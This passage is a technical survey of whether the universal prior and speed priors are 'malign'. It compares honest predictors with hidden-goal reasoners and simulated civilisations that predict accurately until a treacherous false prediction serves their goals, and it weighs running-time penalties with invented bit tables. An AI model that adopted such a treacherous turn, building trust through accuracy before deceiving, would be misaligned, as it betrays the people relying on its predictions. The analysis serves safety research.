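Cohen also offered a version that needs less compute. It uses some search procedure, ψ, and stops at the first fast approximation within a small margin of ν. Christiano objected that the brute-force search in the first version would be so slow that a prior with a serious compute penalty would give it almost no weight. For the second version, he asked what ψ would be. He argued that almost any capable agent could serve as ψ, with a few extra bits for it to understand its situation. He challenged Cohen to name a search procedure for which every such agent would be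 either slower or longer than the procedure.

Cohen had no specific procedure in mind when he proposed this, but he suggested that a powerful heuristic search might have a short description. He thought that code for reasoning already contains most of the code for treachery only if it simulates aliens or a general intelligence. Christiano later said he had misunderstood a detail of Cohen's version of the speed prior during this exchange, although Cohen didn't think the detail changed anything.

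In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, Jessica Taylor examined whether an agent with other goals could be indispensable. In Taylor's example, a designer who wants a rocket to Neptune can think about rockets directly or simulate an alien civilisation and ask it for a design. The aliens may have good reasons to provide a rocket that works, but they might also fill it with robots that serve their own values.

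Taylor's toy version explains why the designer might accept such a rocket. A design works if a hash function, which is very hard to reverse, turns it into a string that starts with 100 zeros. The designer can easily check a design, but finding one by trial and error would take about 10^30 attempts. The aliens know two working designs, one safe and one treacherous, and they send the treacherous one. The designer uses it because the designer prefers a treacherous rocket that works to no working rocket.

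If the designer knew everything the aliens knew, it would ignore their message and choose the safe design. Taylor argued that the designer should in principle be able to learn what they know, since it is running the simulation. It might not be able to if simulating agents with different values were the most efficient way to discover some facts, and it couldn't use the agents' knowledge without relying on what they chose to send. She called this case an "interesting failure of the orthogonality thesis", the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

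One reader replied that extracting the knowledge was probably possible but would conflict with running efficiently. This was only an intuition, but it matters because the honest reasoner has to be both short and fast enough to keep its weight.

Logical inductors are one candidate for a general reasoner without a goal of its own. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them, by running a market in which trading programs bet on the statements. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives a hypothesis that applies such an algorithm to a given physics as an example of "both compact and efficient" reasoning. This hypothesis doesn't have to simulate the universe, so a penalty on running time wouldn't necessarily remove it.

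But Taylor pointed out that logical inductors have a version of the rocket problem. Some traders have information about a computation that the inductor can at first get only from their trades. A trader with a hidden goal could presumably trade honestly to gain influence and then use it to pursue that goal. So a search procedure with no goal of its own can still depend on components that have goals.

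### Accuracy compared with other goals

If an equally good reasoner can serve any goal, as the orthogonality thesis suggests, the comparison depends on the length of the code that specifies each goal. In *Open question*, Christiano describes the intuition that a predictor could skip the reasoning about whether to predict well and go straight to "yes". A short reasoner that does this has accuracy as its goal, and its program must still specify what accuracy is.

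Let p be the number of bits needed to specify the narrow goal of accuracy, and s the number a hidden-goal reasoner needs to understand its situation. If both kinds share the rest of their code, a hidden-goal reasoner is shorter when its goal takes fewer than p − s bits. With p = 20 and s = 15, as in the table, the goal must take 4 bits or fewer. If no goal's code is the beginning of another's, at most 16 goals can be that short. An agent that follows the most probable model is then safe from these reasoners unless one of those goals gives a capable reasoner a reason to predict well.

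The mixture depends on all the suitable goals together. Give each possible goal a weight of 2^(−length of its code), so that the weights sum to at most 1, and let f be the total weight of the hidden goals that accurate prediction serves for now. The combined odds are:

weight of hidden-goal reasoners / weight of honest reasoner = f · 2^(p − s)

Neither n nor N appears in this formula, so the world's complexity makes no difference once both reasoners can handle it. If f is one half and s is zero, the hidden-goal reasoners outweigh the honest one by about 500,000 to 1. If s is 15, they still outweigh it by 16 to 1, even though the honest reasoner may be the most probable single model. If s is 25, the honest reasoner outweighs them by 64 to 1.

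We can expect p to be small because scoring a forecast's accuracy takes only a short formula and the forecasts and past observations already in the program's memory. The requirement to ignore the forecast's effects might add bits, although a search like Cohen's meets it automatically by scoring candidates only against ν.

Christiano's case depends on a large f and a small s. He argued that a wide range of goals give an agent a reason to predict well, and that some of them may be easier to specify than accuracy. A capable reasoner might also work out its own situation from what it observes, which would take computation instead of bits. But many short goals give no reason to predict anything. For example, a program might be able to achieve the goal of keeping a memory cell at 1 internally. A goal that rewards influence has to refer to something outside the program, and this reference also takes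 bits.

Nobody has measured p, s or f, and a few bits either way can reverse the result. The formula also assumes that someone has to write the reasoner into the program. Christiano noted that ψ could instead be something like a simulated petri dish, in which an agent eventually evolves and gains influence over the output. The program would then need to contain only the rules of the dish and a way to read its output.

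## Simulated civilisations in the universal prior

The universal prior penalises a program's length but not its running time, so a short program can simulate an entire universe for billions of years. Christiano argued in a 2016 essay that programs of this kind probably form the largest part of the universal prior whenever someone uses it to make an important decision. Such a program specifies a simple universe in a few bits and runs it until intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants realise that a universe as simple as theirs has weight in the prior, and they take control of the part of their universe that the program reads as output. They then produce accurate predictions until a false one would serve their goals. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument and estimates some of the quantities in it.

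Cohen's comparison between a predictor and the same predictor plus a treacherous turn doesn't apply directly here. As Xu points out, the program contains the laws of a universe whose inhabitants decide on the turn, rather than instructions for the turn itself.

### The cost of locating a camera

Suppose an agent wants to predict a camera's data. One honest program simulates the whole universe from its beginning and reads off what the camera records. Xu thinks this program could be shorter than one that simulates only the Earth, because the universe probably had simpler starting conditions than the Earth did.

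The program also has to specify the camera's location in space and time. Picking one cubic metre out of the observable universe takes about 268 bits, and picking one second out of the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang takes another 59. Further instructions must turn a physical state, such as the magnetization of a piece of a hard drive, into the sequence of bits that the agent receives. Some places have short descriptions, but nothing in the laws of physics distinguishes a particular camera. Specifying the camera may therefore take more bits than specifying the laws.

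### The cost of an inhabited universe

Xu estimated the length of a program for an inhabited universe using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Programmers competing to write short code have implemented the rule in as few as 6 bytes, and a friend of Xu's thought this code contained about 4 bytes of information. Xu allowed 8 bytes for an 8 × 8 starting pattern and 2 for instructions to read a certain cell at regular intervals. He rounded the total to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gave a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

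The estimate for the starting pattern is the weakest. Patterns of 10 cells can grow forever in the Game of Life, and a 12-cell pattern copies itself in a variant of the game, but nobody has shown that any 64-cell pattern leads to intelligent life. Even the top of Xu's range is small compared with the million bytes he thought the agent would have observed by the time of an important decision, but this comparison is inconclusive because the honest program has to account for the same million bytes.

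The inhabitants also need an output channel, which is the part of their universe that the program reads. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. People could control this program's predictions by moving iron. The program is too complicated to have much weight in the prior, but inhabitants who know their own physics could list the simplest output channels in their universe and write to many of them at once.

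The inhabitants cannot influence many of the simplest channels, because these start at time zero, long before there is any life. The honest program must also skip billions of years before its camera exists. A large round number takes few bits to specify, so a late start can add little to the length of either program. A program might also start reading only when a certain pattern appears, and the inhabitants could create a pattern that would never occur naturally.

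### The anthropic update

The inhabitants still have to decide which sequence to write. They look for places where someone uses the universal prior to make an important decision, because they gain nothing from predicting, for example, the weather on a lifeless planet. They then divide their effort among the data streams that those decision-makers observe. Christiano called this restriction to important cases the anthropic update.

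The simulated civilisation's program saves bits because its inhabitants find the data streams that inform decisions by computation, which the universal prior does not penalise. If they target 10^15 streams equally, each stream gets 10^-15 of the program's weight, which is equivalent to adding about 50 bits to the program's length. The honest program has to specify its camera's location among all the places in a universe, most of which contain nobody making a decision.

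The inhabitants can also choose their targets by reference machine, ignoring people whose machine makes the inhabitants' universe complicated, because they have little influence over them. Xu guessed that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would use a suitable machine, and that about one decision in a thousand would be important. Concentrating on those cases multiplies the inhabitants' weight in each by 10^9 to 10^12, equivalent to 30 to 40 bits. Changing the reference machine is therefore a weak defence if the inhabitants can predict the change, because inhabitants of different universes will target people who use the new machine. Xu suggested choosing the machine using very precise historical data, which would take a lot of computation to simulate.

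An invented example shows how the costs might compare:

| Cost in bits | Honest program | Inhabited universe |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and starting conditions | 200 | 200 |
| Locating the camera, or the output channel | 400 | 60 |
| Inhabitants who choose to do this | 0 | 20 |
| Choosing this data stream from a quadrillion | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 600 | 330 |

The inhabitants lead by 270 bits, or about 10^81 to 1. Most of this lead comes from the bits the honest program needs to locate the camera. If it could do that in 100 bits, it would lead by 30.

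### Whether the inhabitants can find the channel

Cohen thought the inhabitants of a simulated universe couldn't know which channel to control. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), his reply to Christiano's essay, describes a computer that writes its output on a separate tape. Nothing in the simulated universe depends on that tape, so the inhabitants can never observe it. For every program that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally probable program that writes a 0.

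In the discussion that followed, Cohen gave an example with 80 output instructions, each of which could be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". If the inhabitants know everything about their universe except these instructions, there are 3^80 equally likely possibilities, so guessing the right one takes about 127 bits, however intelligent they are.

Christiano replied that the honest program also needs the right output instructions, and that a camera is particularly awkward to read because its builders weren't trying to make its data easy for a program to extract. The inhabitants can choose the most probable channel they can control, while the camera is one arbitrary channel. They might write their message in huge structures or in the highest-energy events in their universe, or build vast numbers of cameras.

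He also explained why confusing 0 with 1 wouldn't reverse the inhabitants' influence. If the agent has observed a long sequence and the inhabitants want it to predict a 1 next, they write the whole sequence followed by a 1. If the channel swaps the two symbols, every bit comes out wrong, so the program fails to match the data and loses its weight long before the important prediction. Only programs in which the inhabitants guessed the symbols correctly remain.

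Cohen later conceded that the inhabitants aren't completely ignorant, because they know the output probably has a short description given their universe, but he still thought this gave them extremely limited control. Christiano seems to be right that ignorance about the output doesn't itself favour the honest program. The outcome depends on whether a channel the inhabitants would choose is more probable than the camera, which neither Cohen nor Christiano could calculate.

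### A direct program for important data

If important data streams are worth targeting, an honest program might target them without simulating any civilisation. It would find sequences that people use for important decisions and output them with no treacherous turn. Christiano had already anticipated this competitor in an essay and argued that it would be too long, because a program has to describe the universal prior in order to find the people using it. He thought even a simple interpreter for a programming language is much longer than the simplest universes written in that language. Cohen thought the inhabitants of a simulated civilisation would face a similar overhead.

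Cohen then estimated the penalty for each step. His ranges are 50% intervals for what he would estimate after another hour of thought.

| Step | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent life emerges | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program's output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| The inhabitants guess a channel they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to write important data streams | 15 | 8–35 |
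| They make a treacherous turn | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the inhabitants | 96 | |
| Direct program for important data streams | 30 | 18–100 |

These estimates give the direct program a 66-bit lead, or odds of about 7 × 10^19 to 1. Christiano objected to how Cohen divided up the bits. He proposed replacing the first three steps with one program that scans many possible universes for messages their inhabitants left to be found. The direct program already scans universes for important decisions, and Christiano thought a message designed to be found would be easier to specify than an important decision.

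Cohen agreed that this would save many bits. He tentatively estimated that the two scanning programs would differ in length by no more than about 8 to 15 bits. The inhabitants would still need up to 20 bits for the last two steps, although Christiano thought the scan might make most of the first step unnecessary. On these estimates, the result could be anything from a 10-bit lead for the inhabitants to a 35-bit lead for the direct program. Cohen's original 66-bit lead therefore depended largely on assuming that the inhabitants had to find a channel by themselves.

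### Whether the inhabitants would try

The 20 bits for the last two steps imply that only about one civilisation in a million would try to manipulate the prior. Christiano found this surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible".

Cohen based the 5 bits for a treacherous turn on a simulated civilisation's concern for its survival. If the inhabitants think someone is running their universe only because its output matches some data, they may fear that a false prediction would make that person stop running it. Cohen therefore thought nearly every civilisation trying to control its output would be trying to survive.

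Christiano answered that nobody runs these programs. He had in mind a system that reasons abstractly about the universal prior, so the inhabitants are imagined and a false prediction doesn't end anything. But this makes the inhabitants' motive less clear, because they have a reason to act only if their choice affects what the system concludes about them. Christiano acknowledged that the whole argument fails if no civilisation reasons this way.

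The resources needed for the attempt matter less. A civilisation could make the attempt with a probability of 1%, which would reduce its expected use of resources a hundredfold and its weight by only 7 bits. Cohen objected that randomizing reduces the benefit by the same factor, as when someone who thinks shoes are too expensive buys them with a probability of 1%. This objection assumes that influence is proportional to weight, which it isn't. If the inhabitants outweigh the honest program by 1,000 to 1, halving their weight only reduces their share of the prediction from 99.9% to 99.8%.

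Different civilisations might also push the same prediction in different directions. Xu replied that the simplest universe might outweigh all the others, and that each of a hundred equally influential civilisations could act with 1% probability and get everything it wanted one time in a hundred.

### An uncomputable prior inside a computable universe

No program can compute the universal prior, so the inhabitants of a computable universe can't compute it or simulate a universe in which someone does. Anyone they find in a simulation must be using a computable approximation, and controlling that approximation isn't the same as controlling the prior.

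The inhabitants may not need an exact calculation, however. A website's owner can raise the site's search ranking without a copy of the search engine, because a rough idea of how it ranks sites is enough. Similarly, the inhabitants could use a cruder model of the prior, which takes less compute, to estimate which data streams matter and whether their own universe would have much weight. They can't watch their own future output in a simulation, because a simulation that contains itself always runs behind, but they can try to predict that output by reasoning.

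This answers the objection about computability but leaves a problem with speed. Practical approximations will probably favour programs that give answers quickly, and simulating a universe is slow. The inhabitants could then have almost no influence over the predictors people use, even if they greatly influence the universal prior. Christiano's abstract reasoner avoids this problem only if it tries to estimate the universal prior itself, including the weight of programs far too slow to run.

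### The simulation argument and Wyeth's change of mind

David Matolcsi claimed in 2024 that the argument about the universal prior is a special case of a simpler argument about simulations. The simpler argument doesn't depend on program length. If civilisations run many simulations of people making important decisions, most people who seem to be making such decisions are in simulations, and they should expect the simulators to interfere.

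Wei Dai connected the two arguments by counting replicas. Suppose a real planet and its simulators are in universes with the same laws of physics and equally simple starting conditions. The simulators build a trillion physical replicas of the planet. A program that predicts what someone on the planet sees must specify a location in one of these universes, which takes about as many bits for a replica as for the original. Each replica therefore has roughly the same weight as the real planet, and together they outweigh it by about a trillion to one, or 40 bits.

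Cole Wyeth, who studies agents like AIXI, had accepted that the universal prior might give simulations substantial weight but didn't consider this a fault. He thought that if the evidence really suggests we are in a simulation, we should believe it too. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he explains that conversations at a conference convinced him the prior is mistaken. It doesn't include the fact that a computer somewhere in the universe is making the predictions, so under the prior the observations could just as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. A program that models the universe directly therefore needs extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to a predictor. Most of these bits are unnecessary if the program instead models simulators who care only about decision-makers, because their choice of what to simulate already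 supplies that information.

A person already knows that anything reasoning about the universe is part of it, so they don't need a simulator to explain why they are part of it too. Under the universal prior, it is a surprising coincidence that the reasoner is part of the universe. Wyeth compares the resulting inference to arguing for God from the fact that one is a thinking being and not a rock.

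Vanessa Kosoy made a similar diagnosis in a review of Xu's post. She thought the problem would affect any sufficiently powerful agent that prefers simple explanations and treats its hypotheses as claims about its own observations. She proposed that hypotheses instead describe the physical world, without a separate rule connecting it to the agent's sensors. This would remove the simulators' largest simplicity advantage but would not rule them out.

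Wyeth still doubts that the argument works. The simulators' universe must be simple, but it must also produce intelligent life fairly early, since a very late moment may take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must have plenty of computing power and must care about other universes, and he suspects that caring about them is a philosophical mistake. He also expects the simulators' influence to fade. The number of short descriptions is limited, so easily specified moments for interfering must become rarer, and an agent that never sees interference will gradually learn not to expect it. Dai had argued earlier that the simulators' weight need not fall, because they could keep starting new simulations from the current state of the real planet. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", though he no longer sees an obvious logical flaw in the argument.

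In another review of Xu's post, John Wentworth had used Solomonoff's error bound to reach a more optimistic conclusion. With enough data, the universal prior predicts as well as the best program, so inhabitants who keep making false predictions lose their influence. Wentworth noted that the bound fails when the world responds to the predictions, as it does for AIXI. A reply added that the inhabitants could predict accurately except on important decisions for which the agent gets no feedback, or gets it too late to recover.

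### What fits within a compute limit

A limit on program length alone wouldn't exclude the inhabited universes. One commenter on Xu's post calculated that if every atom in the universe checked one program per Planck time, the shortest meaningful interval in physics, they could cover only programs of up to about 800 bits before the universe ran down. That limit would exclude a million-bit approximation of physics but not Xu's 128-bit universe.

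Running time is a much stronger constraint. Suppose intelligent life needs a grid of 10^20 cells and 10^20 time steps, an invented and possibly generous estimate. The program then makes 10^40 cell updates before its inhabitants can reason about the prior. At 10^18 updates per second, a computer would need more than 20,000 times the age of the universe to run it. Any realistic cap on running time excludes this program, and so does a penalty of 0.004 bits per update, which adds up to 4 × 10^37 bits. A penalty that grows only with the logarithm of running time would be just 133 bits, less than half of the inhabitants' lead in the earlier example.

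A realistic cap also excludes the honest program that simulates our universe and reads the camera. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter defended a version of Solomonoff's method that caps program length and running time, because it keeps an error bound relative to every program within the caps. Another replied that its hypotheses would no longer describe the universe. The search would keep whatever fast program worked, plausibly a more efficient learning algorithm with its own prior and perhaps goals. The bound on total error would still allow such a program to wait and then make one harmful prediction.

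The programs that remain therefore include the short reasoners that Christiano expected to beat written-out approximations. Such a reasoner can be influenced by a civilisation without simulating it. In the discussion of Wentworth's review, Kosoy argued that a predictor could work out which civilisations would want to simulate its situation and infer what they would do. Another participant thought the problem unlikely to be very important in realistic cases, because a predictor that relies on hypotheses much smarter than itself is using its computing power badly. Wyeth also considers the difficulty of reasoning about the simulators an obstacle, since a predictor that can't work out what they want has no particular false prediction to make on their behalf.

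## Pricing running time: the trade-off between short programs and fast ones

A penalty on running time lowers the weight of slow programs by an amount that depends on how the penalty grows. If it grows with the logarithm of running time, doubling the time always adds one bit, whether from ten steps to twenty or from a billion to two billion. If it grows in proportion to running time, doubling the time doubles the penalty. A logarithmic penalty barely changes the order of most models, while a proportional penalty can reverse it.

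### Charging for the logarithm of time

The computer scientist Leonid Levin measured the complexity of a string x by adding a program's length to the logarithm of its running time:

Kt(x) = minimum over programs p of [length(p) + log2 t(p, x)]

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps program p takes to print x. A running time of a million steps counts as about 20 extra bits of program length.

This sum comes from an efficient way to run all programs at once, in phases. Phase i runs every program of at most i bits for 2^(i − l) steps, where l is the program's length. Each extra bit of length halves a program's time, and each new phase doubles it. A program therefore prints x in phase i if its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, a paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, calls this procedure FAST. It produces every computable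 string as quickly as the fastest program for that string, apart from a constant factor. The factor can be enormous because it roughly doubles with each bit of that program's length.

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed a prior based on this procedure and on the postulate that the total weight of everything FAST cannot compute within time t is inversely proportional to t. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so it gets half as much probability. Within a phase, a program of n bits has weight 2^(−n), as in the universal prior.

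Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that a single program p therefore contributes 2^(−2·length) / t(p, x) to the probability of x, up to a constant factor. Length counts twice because a longer program finishes in a later phase and also has less weight within each phase. They proposed a variant in which length counts once, so a program contributes 2^(−length) / t(p, x). The negative base-2 logarithm of this contribution is exactly Levin's sum.

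In both priors, if one program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in f(n) steps and others need g(n) steps, where g grows faster than f, the slower programs' share of the weight falls to zero as n increases. This doesn't rule out hidden-goal models that are slower than honest ones only by a constant factor. A model that takes 10,000 times as long as an honest one for every prediction has an extra penalty of about 13 bits, which is the same at the billionth prediction as at the first.

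Filan and colleagues also proved the first bounds on how well speed priors predict. Their variant does well when some program can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length. If the sequence is also deterministic, the number of prediction errors grows only with the logarithm of its length. For example, if a 500-bit program generates the sequence at a billion steps per symbol, the bound is about 760 errors in the first million symbols, plus roughly 1.4 more each time the sequence doubles in length. Like Solomonoff's bound, it limits the number of errors but not when they happen or how much harm they do.

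In a noisy environment, the predictor's expected loss over n symbols exceeds that of a predictor given the true probabilities by at most O(√(n log n)). Filan and colleagues could not prove a comparable bound for Schmidhuber's original prior and suspect that none holds. A program that produces random data reads the random bits as part of its input, and the original prior penalizes each of those bits twice. For deterministic sequences, the original prior has the same logarithmic bound as the variant.

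These priors are computable but slow to compute. A good approximation of Schmidhuber's prior takes time exponential in the length of the string, and the known method for the variant takes doubly exponential time. Neither prior is computable in polynomial time. If one were, a polynomial-time program could compute its prediction at each step and output the opposite symbol. The predictor would then be wrong every time on a sequence that it should learn with few errors. A predictor of this kind therefore can't belong to the class of fast programs whose outputs it predicts well.

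### Charging for every step

A penalty proportional to running time is much harsher. Cohen and colleagues used one in a May 2019 version of their paper, then later replaced it with a penalty on memory. Their agent acts in episodes, each with a fixed number of rounds of action and observation. A world-model is a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with a fixed set of rules, with a limit on how many steps it may run per episode. A limit of ℓ steps multiplies the model's prior weight by β^ℓ, which is a penalty of λ·ℓ bits. Each machine also gets a one-off allowance of extra steps to set up a simulation of the world before the regular limit applies.

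| Prior | Cost of a program in bits |
|---|---|
| Universal prior | length |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2 × length + log2(total steps) |
| Variant by Filan and colleagues | length + log2(total steps) |
| Factor β per step | length + λ × (steps per episode) |

The choice of reference machine matters far more when the penalty is proportional to running time than when it is logarithmic. Filan and colleagues assume that their reference machine can simulate any other with at most polynomial overhead. Such overhead might square the number of steps, from a million to a trillion. That would raise a logarithmic penalty from about 20 bits to about 40, and a proportional penalty with λ = 0.01 from 10,000 bits to 10 billion.

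### An example with four models

The lengths and times below are invented for illustration. Model A is a simulated civilisation, B is a compact reasoner with a hidden goal, and C is a specialised honest predictor. D is C with added instructions for a treacherous turn. All four assign the same probabilities to everything the agent has observed so far, so only their lengths and running times affect their ranking. The last four columns give each model's total penalty in bits, and the model with the lowest penalty has the highest weight.

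| Model | Length in bits | Steps per episode | λ = 0.000001 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.1 | Logarithmic charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,500 | 1,000,500 | 100,000,500 | 530 |
| B | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,001 | 6,000 | 105,000 | 5,020 |
| C | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,100 | 60,000 | 50,017 |
| D | 50,100 | 100,100 | 50,100 | 50,200 | 60,110 | 50,117 |

Two models tie when λ equals the difference in their lengths divided by the difference in their steps. A is 4,500 bits shorter than B but takes 999 million more steps, so they tie when λ is about 4.5 × 10^-6. B is 45,000 bits shorter than C but takes 900,000 more steps, so they tie at λ = 0.05. The simulated civilisation (A) therefore leads below 4.5 × 10^-6, the hidden-goal reasoner (B) leads from there up to 0.05, and the honest predictor (C) leads above that. Dai expected a similar order in the 2019 discussion,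 where he thought a substantial penalty on running time would remove evolved life but leave a directly written artificial intelligence in first place.

D never leads, because it is longer and slower than C. Cohen's original argument holds for D, but the threat to C comes from a different model. A and B are much shorter than C because they don't contain C's finished prediction method.

Under a logarithmic penalty on running time, A still ranks first by almost 4,500 bits. Being a thousand times slower than B adds only 10 bits to A's penalty, and A would have to take more than 10^1,360 steps per episode before B ranked above it. Any logarithmic penalty of this size has the same weakness, because differences in program length can easily reach thousands of bits, while differences in the logarithm of running time rarely exceed a few hundred.

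B leads over a wide range of λ, with an upper end about 11,000 times the lower end. But a reasoner doesn't have to have a hidden goal. Suppose B has an honest twin that takes the same number of steps and has accuracy as its goal. The penalties on their steps cancel, so the shorter program leads at every λ, by about 10^30 to 1 if the difference is 100 bits. If the twin is the shorter one, the agent follows an honest model throughout the range. The penalty on time removes A and holds back C, but it doesn't affect which of the two reasoners leads.

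A penalty on running time could favour the honest twin if the twin were faster. It might be, because an honest reasoner doesn't have to consider whether accuracy still serves another goal. If the twin is 100 bits longer than B, it overtakes B only when λ exceeds 100 divided by the number of steps saved. If it saved 2,000 of B's million steps, λ would have to exceed 0.05, which is just below the value at which C takes over anyway. If it saved 10,000, λ would have to exceed only 0.01. The penalty can therefore favour an honest reasoner over a dishonest one only if scheming takes up a noticeable share of the computation.

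### Whether generality costs speed

Cohen expected hidden-goal models to be much slower than honest ones because they need general machinery. A universal machine takes more than one step to imitate each step of another machine. Similarly, he thought an intelligent agent that works out a prediction method and then runs it would be slower than a machine that runs only that method. He thought that throughout computation, a system that can handle more kinds of task will be worse at each of them.

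Christiano disagreed, because every program already runs on the reference machine. A program could let its simulated inhabitants write new code for that machine and then hand control to that code. He thought this would add little to the program's length. Once written, the new code would run at full speed with no overhead, and the inhabitants might even find a faster method than the honest model uses.

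Dai had the same idea but realised that some machines don't permit this. He compared the reference machine to the programming language C, which he supposed has no instruction to run a string of text as fast as ordinary C code. Christiano agreed that his argument works only on some universal machines. He wanted a machine that defines a speed prior to run arbitrary programs without much slowdown, for the same reason that one wants it to be universal. But he was willing to give up this ability if doing so helped with safety.

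In Cohen's design, each world-model is a Turing machine that can't rewrite its own rules. A reasoner that invents a new method has to imitate it using the rules it already has, which is slow. Dai answered that the most probable reasoner's rules could already include the most important inner loops of the prediction method, which are short pieces of code that run many times. Christiano added that building the innermost part of a single loop into the rules would recover almost all of the lost time.

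Suppose, continuing the invented example, that B is slow because it runs C's prediction method through an interpreter that takes ten steps for each of C's. Suppose also that C spends 99% of its time in one loop that takes 200 bits to describe. Giving B this loop as a built-in routine produces a model that could be called B+:

| Model | What is built in | Length in bits | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
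| B | Nothing | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| B+ | One inner loop | 5,200 | 109,000 |
| D | The whole prediction method | 50,100 | 100,100 |

B+ takes 99,000 steps for the loop and 10,000 for everything else. It is only 9% slower than C but 44,800 bits shorter, so C overtakes it only when λ reaches about 5. Adding one short loop has raised the λ at which the honest predictor overtakes its rival by a factor of 100.

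Cohen argued that models of this kind lie on a scale between two harmless extremes: a short program with a lot of overhead, and a program with every routine built in, which is just the honest predictor plus a turn. He expected the models in between to gain speed only by giving up their advantage in length, and he asked Christiano for a specific inner loop that would break this pattern. Christiano didn't name one before the discussion moved on.

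Whether B+ is realistic depends on where a good predictor spends its running time. It might spend nearly all its steps in a short piece of code, such as a loop that multiplies large matrices, as much scientific software does. In that case, the middle of Cohen's scale is more dangerous than either end. If the time is spread over thousands of special cases, a reasoner would have to build in most of them to be fast, and Cohen's expectation would be right.

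B+ must also work out the rest of the prediction method for itself. The example assumes that it does this once, during the one-off allowance of steps, and keeps the result in working memory. If the allowance is too small, the reasoner's steps per episode must cover this work too, and its speed advantage over B shrinks.

### A table computed in advance

A penalty on computation time achieves little if it applies to running a model but not to building one. Cohen's first design had this flaw. A program wrote out the rules of a Turing machine, which then made the predictions. The prior penalized the program's length and the number of steps the machine took, but not the time the program spent writing the rules.

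Christiano showed how a program could exploit this. Suppose that simulating the real physics takes at least 10^15 steps per episode and that β is 0.999. The running-time penalty for simulating the physics directly is then at least 1.4 trillion bits. A second program simulates the same physics beforehand, for every possible sequence of actions and observations in the first N episodes. It stores the predictions in a table and writes out a machine that only looks up the answers. The table is huge, but the program that creates it is only slightly longer than the direct simulation, because it needs only a few extra instructions and a description of N.

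A very large N takes few bits to describe. For example, 10^(10^100) is far more episodes than an agent could experience, but it can be described in a few dozen symbols. The honest simulation would overtake the table only when every number large enough to cover the agent's history took about a trillion bits to describe. Christiano put this point at a "busy beaver" number for programs of a trillion bits. Busy beaver numbers measure the longest time that a program of a given size can run before it stops, and they grow faster than any computable function.

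Until then, the penalty on running time has no useful effect, because the slow calculations all happen in the unpenalised stage. A simulated civilisation could also do its thinking in that stage and output a fast machine that predicts well until the chosen moment. Christiano thought hidden-goal models would probably dominate such a prior long before the penalty mattered, although the agent might still be safe in the limit.

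Cohen accepted the objection and suggested also penalizing construction steps, by a milder factor of β^c each, where c is a small constant. How small c can be depends on how much work it takes to build a table. If the program must prepare an answer for every possible sequence of actions, the work grows exponentially with the number of episodes, and even a tiny penalty would prevent it. If the program could foresee the agent's actions, it would need only one calculation per episode, and the penalty would have to be much larger. Christiano pointed out that the program would also have to foresee random observations, which is harder than predicting the agent. Cohen proposed considering β = 0.9 and c = 1/20.

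The May 2019 version avoids the construction stage. It measures a model's size by the number of states, or internal settings, in its Turing machine. A machine with a large table written into its rules needs states for the entries, so the table's full size counts against it. A machine could still use its one-off allowance of steps to build a table in working memory, but the allowance is finite. Cohen and colleagues advise against making it very large, because slow models would take longer to use it up and would keep their weight until they did.

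### Accuracy that accumulates

The May 2019 version applies the penalty β^ℓ once to each model, while evidence accumulates with every episode. Dai noticed that, for any positive β, the agent will therefore converge on the most accurate model in its class.

At λ = 0.06, for example, the honest predictor C leads the reasoner B by 9,000 bits. If B's forecasts are better by an average of 0.01 bits per episode, B catches up after 900,000 episodes. If A is also more accurate than C by 0.01 bits per episode, it needs about 6 billion episodes to catch up, because its penalty is 60 million bits. A larger penalty delays the point at which a more accurate program catches up but doesn't prevent it. Dai concluded that the agent's behaviour would be qualitatively the same for every β, because it would always become more capable over time. He no longer saw why a small β should make it safe.

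Cohen replied that the penalty on running time only has to outweigh length, not accuracy, and only when two models are equally accurate and the dangerous one is slower. Dai asked why this should always be possible, since an honest model can be extremely long and a hidden-goal model may be far shorter. He also worried that an agent that considers many models over its lifetime gives dangerous ones more chances to come first.

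Cohen pointed to the order of the statements in his theorem, which says that one β works for all the dangerous models, even though there are infinitely many. The reason is simple. No program can be shorter than zero bits, so a model's advantage in length over an honest model H can't exceed the length of H. If every equally accurate hidden-goal model needs at least c more steps per episode than H, they all rank below H whenever

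λ > length(H) / c

This answers Dai's worry about the number of models, but the result depends on c. For C, which is 50,000 bits long, rivals that take at least 900,000 extra steps all rank lower if λ is above 0.056. If a rival might need only 9,000 extra steps, as B+ does, λ must be above 5.6, and if one might need only 100, as D does, λ must be above 500. D is longer than C and would lose at any λ, but a much shorter model with D's speed would lose only if λ were high enough. If any equally accurate hidden-goal model is as fast as H, c is zero and the inequality provides no guarantee.

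Cohen and colleagues could assume a positive c because their theorem concerned one kind of dangerous model, which predicts that the agent's reward depends on what happens outside the operator's room after the episode has ended. In the 2019 design, a random choice decides whether the operator takes an amnesia drug before leaving. A dangerous model has to guess this choice to simulate later events, and a wrong guess wastes some computation. This argument gives no minimum slowdown for a general reasoner like B+, which may spend very few steps on its hidden goal.

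### How wide the safe band of β might be

A penalty on running time large enough to rule out models with hidden goals may also rule out every useful honest model. Dai described the extreme case, in which the fastest model copies random bits directly to its output. Cohen agreed that this model would rank first for a long time and that it isn't dangerous.

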